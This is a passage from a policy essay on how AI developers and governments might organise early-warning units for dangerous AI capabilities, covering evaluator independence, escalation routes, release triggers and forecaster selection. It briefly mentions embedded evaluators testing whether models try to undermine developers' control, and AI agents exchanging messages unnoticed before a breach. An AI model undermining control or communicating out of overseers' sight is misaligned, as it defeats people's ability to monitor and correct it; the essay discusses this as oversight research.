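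This is one judgement, and people remember dissenters who turned out to be right. INR's independence did not stop it from sharing the other agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Still, a small office with its own chain of command held to a correct minority view when larger ones did not. A dissent at the back of a long document is easy to miss, so an AI unit would do better with a rule that puts it on the first page, with a sentence on what the reader should do differently if the minority is right.

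### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government's main AI testing body lost several kinds of independence within about eight months of 2026. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its scientists examine unreleased models from companies that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

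In April 2026 Collin Burns became director of CAISI and lost the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic. The reason may not have been purely political, since a former employee might favour an old employer. But most people who understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and an agency can keep its director out of decisions about a former employer. Two months later, the Commerce Department, which hosts CAISI, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company and the Pentagon. A host in conflict with a company is poorly placed to decide who may evaluate that company's models.

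Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The department gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director while he looked for a permanent one.

By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November, while Raman was still doing both jobs, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed that the centre's officials had been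 asked to report informally to a White House office.

The news about the reporting line comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that officials were making decisions of great public consequence without explaining them publicly. Others think reporting to the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

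This is the argument between Kent and Gates again, and the supporters of the new line have a point. A warning about a dangerous model does more good in the White House than in a technical report that no official reads, particularly now that Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force there. But an informal line is the worst way to get this benefit. Unless someone has written down who may ask for what, nobody can later check whether the White House received a finding, asked for a change or told the centre to drop a subject.

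The halt in publication also makes the centre's silence less informative. Suppose a bank's security chief thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a dangerous gain will arrive this quarter. The centre would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time if one were coming and 10 per cent of the time if not. When the centre publishes freely, a quarter without a warning lowers the chief's estimate to about 5 per cent. If officials hold back half of the warnings, it lowers the estimate only to about 14 per cent. If the centre never publishes, the estimate stays at 20 per cent, so the bank loses the reassurance as well as the warnings.

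Representative Jay Obernolte of California wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. A statute would protect the centre's existence better than a director's order protected the American warning officer's post, but it wouldn't by itself settle who appoints the centre's director or who may stop a report.

Another question is how independent the unit should be from the companies. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the centre should test all frontier models before release, using methods developed together with the developers. Khan (2026) examines this proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and points out that the companies would help design the measurements of themselves. The government lacks the model access, methods and talent to do the work alone, but Khan thinks it could acquire them, so working with the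 companies is a choice made for speed. Speed matters for a unit that has to forecast next year's models. The unit could use the companies' tests and still keep a few of its own that the companies have never seen.

### A team under the head of research

The simplest arrangement in a laboratory is a team that reports to the head of research. Its members can learn about the next training run in casual conversation, but the head of research can reassign them, rename the team or close it.

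OpenAI has closed several internal teams concerned with advanced AI. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team and spread its members across other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, partly because he wanted to publish more freely. A small Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until February 2026.

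OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks dangerous capabilities and so comes closest to an early-warning unit, survived but kept changing leaders. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on reasoning models in July 2024, less than a year after setting up the team. His successor later moved to recruiting. OpenAI advertised for a new head in December 2025 and hired one from Anthropic two months later.

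Technology companies reorganise constantly, and many of the people affected at OpenAI went on doing similar work elsewhere in the company, so these changes don't show that it was suppressing unwelcome forecasts. But a forecasting unit needs years of consistent records to find out whether it is any good, and a team that loses its leader every year or so is unlikely to keep such records. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) uses OpenAI's dismissals of staff to argue against self-policing more generally.

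### An internal audit function

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI developer might do the same. The auditors would, in principle, have unrestricted access to internal information. They could check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what a model does, whether security systems would detect a theft, and whether the people who approve releases follow the company's own rules.

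The company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two under its own chief audit executive. Employees can see more with less risk of leaks, but outsiders are more credible. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination because the company can then give the most sensitive material to its own staff and a narrower selection to outsiders.

Their paper is an argument about design, based on auditing standards and the AI governance literature, so it isn't evidence that audit works in AI laboratories. They found little sign that outside checks yet covered how developers govern themselves. A board dominated by the chief executive won't protect an auditor for long, and they also mention that independence is harder to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

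The usual annual audit would also miss most of what matters in a business where, by Gomez and colleagues' figure, a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits, which would interrupt the safety and research teams more often. Still, a forecasting unit should borrow audit's reporting line. If the board approves the unit's budget and has to agree before anyone dismisses its head, the research director cannot quietly close the unit, and it can still sit among the researchers.

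### Embedded evaluators, promised and delivered

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a separate project that began well before the announcement, according to McCandlish, so they don't show how Anthropic will carry out its pledge.

OpenAI's version is easier to judge because its terms became public in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would see some of the resources that the company's researchers use, such as source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White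 House Accord, a voluntary pact of September 2026.

The best-described agreement is between Apollo Research and OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

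These terms are better than they may sound. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something knows where to be suspicious, and American intelligence analysts in 2002 could not give the public a similar warning. The restrictions on access are harder to defend. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the visiting team and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

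Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule will probably deter worried employees from making contact. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

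Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. That judgement seems fair. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

For forecasting, what the assessments cover matters as much as the access. All four assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one large reinforcement learning run. Testing the checkpoints from that run every few weeks would give an excellent early indicator of what the next model will be able to do, but nobody has asked the evaluators for that forecast.

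### METR and Epoch AI

METR is a non-profit whose home page, *Featured Research*, states that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's salaries by withholding fees, but can refuse its next request for access.

So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access to Anthropic by criticising it. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A few months later Anthropic gave METR access for the longer study. But this is only one company, and it was campaigning for outside evaluation at the time.

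The access is also limited. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Short visits can also make investigators depend on the kind of system they are investigating. After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators had six days in total on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

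Epoch AI, whose capability index appears earlier, works mostly from public information. It can track models from every developer and publish when it likes, but it usually sees a new model when everyone else does. Even a body with no embedded staff can give up some of its independence, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score on the test. Epoch AI later said that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Nobody showed that the score was false, but forecasters who had used it as an indicator had to consider whether it might be.

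| Arrangement | What it can see | Who can hold back its findings | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team under the head of research | Nearly everything, including plans | The head of research | The head of research or chief executive |
| Internal audit | In principle everything | The board | The board |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI, for confidential evidence | OpenAI, by not renewing the agreement |
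| METR and Epoch AI | Public models, and whatever developers share | Developers, for anything confidential | Their funders; developers can end only the access |

### What forecasters need most

Outsiders can check forecasts against what happens, which gives a forecasting unit a protection that auditors lack, although it takes time to work. An auditor's opinion that controls are adequate may never face a clear test, so outsiders have to judge it by the auditor's independence from the company and the evidence presented.

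Suppose executives regularly persuade a unit to write 10 per cent when its staff believe 20, and the staff are right. After 20 such forecasts, about 4 of the events will have happened, when 2 were expected. This is weak evidence of a problem, because 4 or more would happen about 13 per cent of the time even if 10 per cent were correct. After 100 forecasts, about 20 events will have happened, and 20 or more would happen by chance only about one time in 500. Because a small unit may need years to make 100 comparable forecasts, it should give its own number to the board, or to somebody outside the organisation, before any manager sees it. This takes almost no effort and protects the forecast better than a general promise of independence.

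Access to data probably matters even more than independence. METR was just as independent before it went to Anthropic as afterwards, but Zvi reports that its staff had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR raised its estimate to about 2 after seeing the internal evidence. Unlike an auditor, who can work from last year's records, a forecaster needs the data before the event.

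Some proposals would separate the people who estimate risks from those who build the models or manage their safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which draws on interviews with experts, proposes such a team for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI. The team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. The reason for the separation is that people who manage a risk are partly judging their own work when they estimate how much of it remains. But a separate team can easily lose touch with the engineers who know the model's latest behaviour.

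She proposes making reporting automatic. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and the risk team, and would start well below the level at which development had to pause. No such project exists, so the scheme is untested, but a laboratory could adopt the rule now. The host could then no longer decide, case by case, which test results the forecasters see.

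The unit also needs some freedom to choose its questions. The host should be able to add any question it likes, but the unit should keep perhaps a third of its time for questions nobody has requested. Otherwise its forecasts, however good, will address last year's concerns. Secure posts and a budget fixed for several years matter for the same reason as in the old warning offices, and the head should know that an unpopular forecast isn't grounds for removal.

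A forecasting unit can concede more on publication than on any other part of its independence. A private warning can still reach the person who has to act, whereas an audit that outsiders can't read does little for public trust. McCandlish's fear that published details would help rivals go faster is also most reasonable when they concern how capabilities improve. Khan suggests that developers could file a full version of their safety reports confidentially with a regulator, with somebody independent to settle disputes over what the public version leaves out. A unit could do the same with its forecasts and release the original numbers a year later. In exchange for the unit's access, the public would get the forecasts late, which is a real drawback if a forecast concerns something that will harm them within the year. For those cases, the unit needs a right, agreed in advance, to warn the people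 at risk without the host's permission.

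## How senior should the unit be, and who has to act on its warnings?

An early-warning unit needs quick access to someone who can delay a release or order an emergency response, and that person needs a deadline for answering its warnings. Both matter more than the rank of the unit's head. A good forecast from an independent unit is not enough, because leaders have often received accurate warnings from their own intelligence services and done little about them.

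### Warnings that leaders received and did not act on

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) summarises research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive of 1968 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. They concluded that American intelligence had produced unambiguous warnings of all three. The presidents and defence leaders of the time mostly failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which conflicted with them. Before Tet, for example, the Johnson administration had been telling Americans that the war in Vietnam was going well. Accepting a warning of a huge enemy offensive would have meant admitting that this was wrong.

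The agencies could already reach the president, so a more senior messenger probably would not have helped. But people who know that an attack took place find it easier to call the warning clear. Copple also describes a planning meeting at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" means, and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

Copple uses a four-step chain from the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken. An intelligence service has to notice what the enemy is doing, analysts have to interpret it correctly, a decision-maker has to choose to act, and the action has to be the right one. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 41 per cent of the time. If better analysts get their step right 95 per cent of the time, the chain still works only about 49 per cent of the time. The numbers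 are invented, but they show why a host that spends all its money on forecasters may see less improvement than it hoped for.

About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two privates at a radar station saw a large group of aircraft approaching and telephoned the lieutenant on duty. He assumed they were American bombers arriving from the mainland, told the privates to disregard them, and did not radio the aircraft to check. A junior officer could therefore end the warning, although only his superiors could have acted on it properly. The Army and Navy were also under orders to show their intelligence to as few people as possible, and kept some of it from each other. An AI laboratory has good reasons to restrict the results of its cyber tests too, but the people who must respond to those results have to be allowed to see them.

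More recently, American and British intelligence predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead. A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer points out in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that governments imposed their most important sanctions and greatly increased weapons deliveries only after the invasion began. He was leading a company's intelligence team at the time, and the company moved its people out of danger before the invasion.

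Ukraine is weaker evidence of inaction than he suggests. Sanctions are less useful as a threat once they have been imposed, so some governments may have deliberately held them back until Russia invaded. His company also had a much easier decision, since it could bring its staff back if nothing happened. But he usefully points out that nobody in particular is responsible for making sure an intelligence officer's warning leads to a decision by policymakers. He wants organisations to give that responsibility to a named post and to rehearse the response.

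### Rank, layers and the duty to reply

A unit with a senior head can still have several managers between it and the decision-maker, while a junior head may be able to telephone the chief executive. Either way, the person who receives a warning may not have to reply. Whoever sets up the unit should therefore decide separately on the head's rank, the number of managers a warning must pass through, and whether the recipient must reply.

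The old American Watch Committee had generals as members and still hardly changed its methods, so high rank guarantees little. An office can also lose rank without losing access. In January 2026 the Pentagon reorganised its technology offices, including the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds unexpected uses for weapons and other systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*, the office's director lost the status of a principal staff assistant but still works directly with the secretary and deputy secretary. A founder who can't get a senior title for the unit's head may still be able to get them direct access to senior decision-makers.

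Each layer of management that a warning passes through delays action. In a hypothetical example, a unit discovers a dangerous capability in an unfinished model six weeks, or 30 working days, before its planned release. Each layer takes five working days to read the warning, ask questions and pass it on. The executive who can delay the release then needs three days to decide, and the engineers need ten to improve the safeguards.

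| Route to the executive | Working days left on arrival | Days to spare after deciding and acting |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, five days | 25 | 12 |
| Four layers, five days each | 10 | −3 |
| Four layers, one day each | 26 | 13 |

With four slow layers, the warning fails the lead-time condition even though the unit noticed the danger early enough. In the last row, the host gives each manager one working day to comment, after which the warning moves up automatically. This works slightly better than removing three managers, and a large organisation may find it easier to accept. Managers can still add objections, but they can't delay the warning until someone answers them.

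A duty to reply stops recipients from ignoring a warning without responding. Aviation and rail safety offer a working model. When the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must by law respond in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal.

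Ninety days would be far too long to wait for a response to a warning about an AI model that customers will have in six weeks. An AI unit could ask for a response within five working days, and let the recipient accept the warning, reject it with reasons, or ask for one more piece of evidence by a fixed date. This would give the unit a record of who knew what and when, which it needs to learn from its false alarms. The rule is adapted from accident investigation, where the evidence is usually firmer and the pace slower, so a host should try it in an exercise before relying on it.

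### The Office of Net Assessment

Many founders would like to build a small unit with a direct line to senior leaders. For half a century, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment came closest to this. It compares American military strength with that of rivals and looks for dangers decades ahead. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, puts the office's staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million. It was instructed to send its findings directly to the Pentagon's senior leaders, so that the bureaucracy couldn't block them or water them down. Its founding director, Andrew Marshall, ran it from 1973 until he retired in 2015.

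In the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible partner, the office's analysts concluded that China intended to become powerful enough to overturn the American-led order. A CNAS article credits them with anticipating this by several decades. But the article argues for saving the office, and a few famous successes don't show how many of its other forecasts were wrong.

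The direct line also had a drawback. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025), wrote that some of the office's studies went to only one or two readers. Nobody else could use those studies or cite them to defend the office. The newspaper also reported that the office often took on risky research that the rest of the Pentagon was unlikely to do, and sometimes had nothing tangible to show for it.

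On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. His memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), cancelled its contracts, moved its civilian staff to other jobs in the department and sent its military staff back to their services. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had recommended the closure, called the office wasteful and ineffective, and claimed in The Independent that closing it would save over $20 million a year. That is about 0.002 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, so the office's low cost did not prevent its closure.

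The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. The seven-month gap still mattered, because people who had spent years learning a subject had been told to find other work.

An AI unit should copy the direct reporting line but have at least two recipients who can act on its warnings and don't answer to each other, such as a chief executive and a committee of the board. It also needs to work faster, because a report on a model due out next month can't wait to be read the way a study of China in 2020 could wait for a busy secretary.

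### Four government designs

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposed an AI risks council in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Her article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) describes weekly meetings between technical leaders from the laboratories and the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and write a classified assessment with steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what happened next. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

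Easterly thinks the government could do this without a new agency or statute. At CISA she built a similar forum where rival companies shared information about cyber threats. She says it was imperfect but got them to cooperate. That forum had no regular schedule and no one obliged to act, and she wants this one to have both. Without a statute, though, the official could order government scientists to test a model but perhaps not order a company to hand it over. The laboratories' representatives would also help judge warnings about their own products. The official may also stop reading the weekly reports carefully after a few months in which nothing happens. Clearly marking the few assessments that require a decision would help.

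Congress had already created a more senior body with much less urgency, the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) makes the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff its co-chairs and names 11 other officials as members, including the second-highest officers of the armed services. The committee must analyse the likely path of AI towards AGI over several time horizons, assess what adversaries are doing, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI.

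The committee must meet at least once every three months. If it meets quarterly, a signal that arrives at a random time will wait six and a half weeks on average for the next meeting, compared with three and a half days if it meets weekly. The chance that a quarterly meeting falls within the six weeks before a release is about 46 per cent. The committee is therefore better suited to long-range preparation than to warnings about a particular model.

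The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but it is unclear whether it has met. The only document the law requires to be public is the unclassified part of a report to Congress, due on 31 January 2027, and the committee's authority expires at the end of 2027. A month before the April deadline, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans within 60 days (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He also suggested questions, such as how well the United States can predict the capabilities of Chinese frontier models before their release, and which signs, such as power use or chip shipments, would reveal a secret data centre. A forecasting unit could work on these questions between meetings, and the committee could decide how to act on the answers.

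By law, the committee includes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose office has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website listed only two leaders, and an anonymous source suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Giving an official a duty to act on warnings does little good if people outside the office can't find out who holds the post.

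President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has the most powerful recipients for its warnings. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But Clayton already oversees all of the intelligence agencies. The force also has to keep America ahead in AI, which could make it reluctant to hear that a leading American model should be delayed.

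The force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks and other subjects, including the possible effects of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that, under its charter, the force will reportedly consider whether laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement could give a government forecaster regular signals, but for now it is only a question for the report. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force can't replace enforceable rules.

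Departments may also add layers below the task force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department set up its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's. This could help if it gives other agencies a single contact, but an FBI agent's worry about a model could also have to pass through two committees before reaching the White House. CAISSI's informal line to a White House office is shorter, but nobody has published the rules for using it.

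Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. The panel needs only a reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must give the facts and its reasoning. The Commission may then demand documents and test the model, and can go on to require changes.

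"Reason to suspect" is a good standard for a warning, because the panel's experts don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone can investigate. They also don't work for the companies or for the officials who receive the alert. The weak point is that under Article 90 the Commission "may" act on an alert but doesn't have to, and it has no deadline for deciding. The panel also depends on others for information about models still in development.

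| Design | Who receives the warning | Rhythm | What the recipient can do | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly's council (proposed) | One senior White House official | Weekly | Order government tests, start an emergency response, go to the president | Accountable for the next step |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and military leaders | At least quarterly | Set policy and strategy within the Pentagon | None in the law, beyond one report to Congress |
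| Super Intelligence Force | The president and his chief of staff | One report within 120 days | Anything within the president's powers | None announced |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission's AI Office | Whenever the panel has grounds | Demand documents, test models, require changes | None in Article 90 |

The best arrangement would probably combine the EU's legal powers with Easterly's single accountable official. This judgement is based only on the designs, because none of the four has a public record of handling a warning from start to finish.

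### Escalation inside the laboratories

The largest developers have written down how a worrying test result should reach the person who can stop a release, even though in a laboratory that person may work on the same floor as the forecasters. These documents change often, so the versions below are dated.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results. The group judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

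Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions that applied from October 2024 until February 2026, had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model was safe enough to release. To go ahead with a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. This made someone with a great deal of authority responsible for the warning process, but he had also helped lead the research behind the models whose release he helped decide.

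Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sets "alert thresholds" below the levels that the company considers dangerous. When a model reaches one, staff draw up a response plan, which internal councils on AGI safety, responsibility or compliance must approve. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold for cyber ability. It thought a revised model might reach the dangerous level within the next few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

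Of the three procedures, Google DeepMind's is the closest to early warning because it starts before a model is dangerous, but it doesn't clearly require any one person to respond. OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures name the person who decides, but mostly start with a test result that is already alarming. A unit in any of these companies would do well to send its forecasts along the same route as the test results, which executives already know they have to respond to.

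### The Astra decision

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is an example of one of these procedures under pressure. The company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability and told the public within a day, which is unusually fast for a warning in a large organisation.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had therefore agreed in advance to stop, but had not decided which safeguards would allow it to start again. In August it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued other work. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, though the Hugging Face breach was another reason for caution that month. OpenAI began the restricted release two days after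 confirming that Astra was Critical.

The warning changed how OpenAI's staff could work on the model and what customers received. It may have changed the release date little or not at all, but OpenAI hasn't shown what the schedule would otherwise have been. The company wrote the new requirements, judged that it had met them, and stood to earn money once it had. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fitted the schedule to the requirements or the requirements to the schedule.

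By contrast, warning signs before the Hugging Face breach were passed on much less effectively. One team discovered that agents were exchanging messages, but this information never reached the colleagues who needed it. Both cases happened in the same company within about three months. The outcomes probably differed because cyber ability had a written threshold and a group responsible for deciding whether a model had crossed it. If nobody had defined how much communication between agents was too much, no rule required the team to tell anyone. The comparison rests on two incidents, and executives may also pay more attention to a flagship model than to an experiment that is going wrong.

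### Triggers, and hosts that loosen them

Setting a trigger means deciding on the response before the result arrives. The officers in Copple's meeting couldn't agree, even without pressure, on what a clear warning would look like, and executives three weeks from a release are unlikely to do better. Copple advises military planners to stop making plans that need an unambiguous warning and to prepare actions that can begin on ambiguous evidence. For an AI developer, a rise in partial scores might trigger extra tests and tighter security on the model's files, while only a confirmed dangerous ability would delay the release.

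However, the host wrote the trigger and can rewrite it. The best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which once pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

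There is a reasonable case for the change. If only the most careful developer pauses, the world may end up with equally powerful models from companies that take fewer precautions. A promise that a company would probably break under pressure also misleads people who plan around it. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a commitment to publish regular risk reports, which have given METR something specific to criticise.

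But the change makes a warning much harder to act on. Under the old rule, a unit inside Anthropic had to show that a model had crossed a threshold and that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it also has to convince executives that the company is far enough ahead of its rivals to pause. The size of that lead depends on other companies' unreleased models, which the unit knows little about, and an executive who doesn't want to pause can always argue that the lead is too small.

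An earlier loosening came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its security measures had to stop, about a week before it first activated a stricter set of safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it must say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The timing of Anthropic's changes doesn't prove that it made them for convenience, because a company looks at a rule most closely when the rule is about to apply, and may then find real faults in it.

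California's frontier AI law makes such changes more visible by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Only 28 days passed between OpenAI's first finding about Astra and the start of the release, so a developer could in principle change a rule, release a model under it and explain the change afterwards.

A host could protect its triggers by making them slower to loosen than to tighten. The unit could replace a test that every new model passes, or add an earlier trigger, with immediate effect. Weakening the response to a trigger would need the board's approval and, say, 60 days' public notice, and the change wouldn't apply to any model already in training. The board could still waive the rule in an emergency, but the directors would have to sign the waiver and give their reasons before the release. A determined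 host could still abandon its commitments, but the unit's warning, the old trigger and the names of the people who set it aside would all be on record while there was still time to object.

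## Who should staff the unit, and how should they reach a judgement?

Quick access to executives doesn't help much if the unit's forecasts are poor. Research on forecasting shows fairly clearly that a unit can improve them by choosing people for their past accuracy, training them briefly in probability, letting them argue and then combining their estimates. But most of this research concerns elections, wars and treaties. On the few AI questions with known answers, skilled generalists did worse than specialists, so the unit needs both.

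### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had five university groups compete at forecasting world events. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how their own Good Judgment Project won the competition and beat the simple average of the crowd. The project trained its forecasters, had them work in teams, grouped the best ones together and tuned the formulas that combined their answers.

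The project also ran experiments within the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in an online team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid common errors. After the first year, the researchers named the most accurate 2 per cent, 60 people, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams.

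The table gives second-year results for forecasts made midway through the time each question was open. An error score of 0 is perfect, and always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.5.

| Group | Error score | Improvement on untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.39 | – |
| Trained individuals | 0.36 | 8% |
| Untrained teams | 0.32 | 18% |
| Trained teams | 0.28 | 28% |
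| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 51% |

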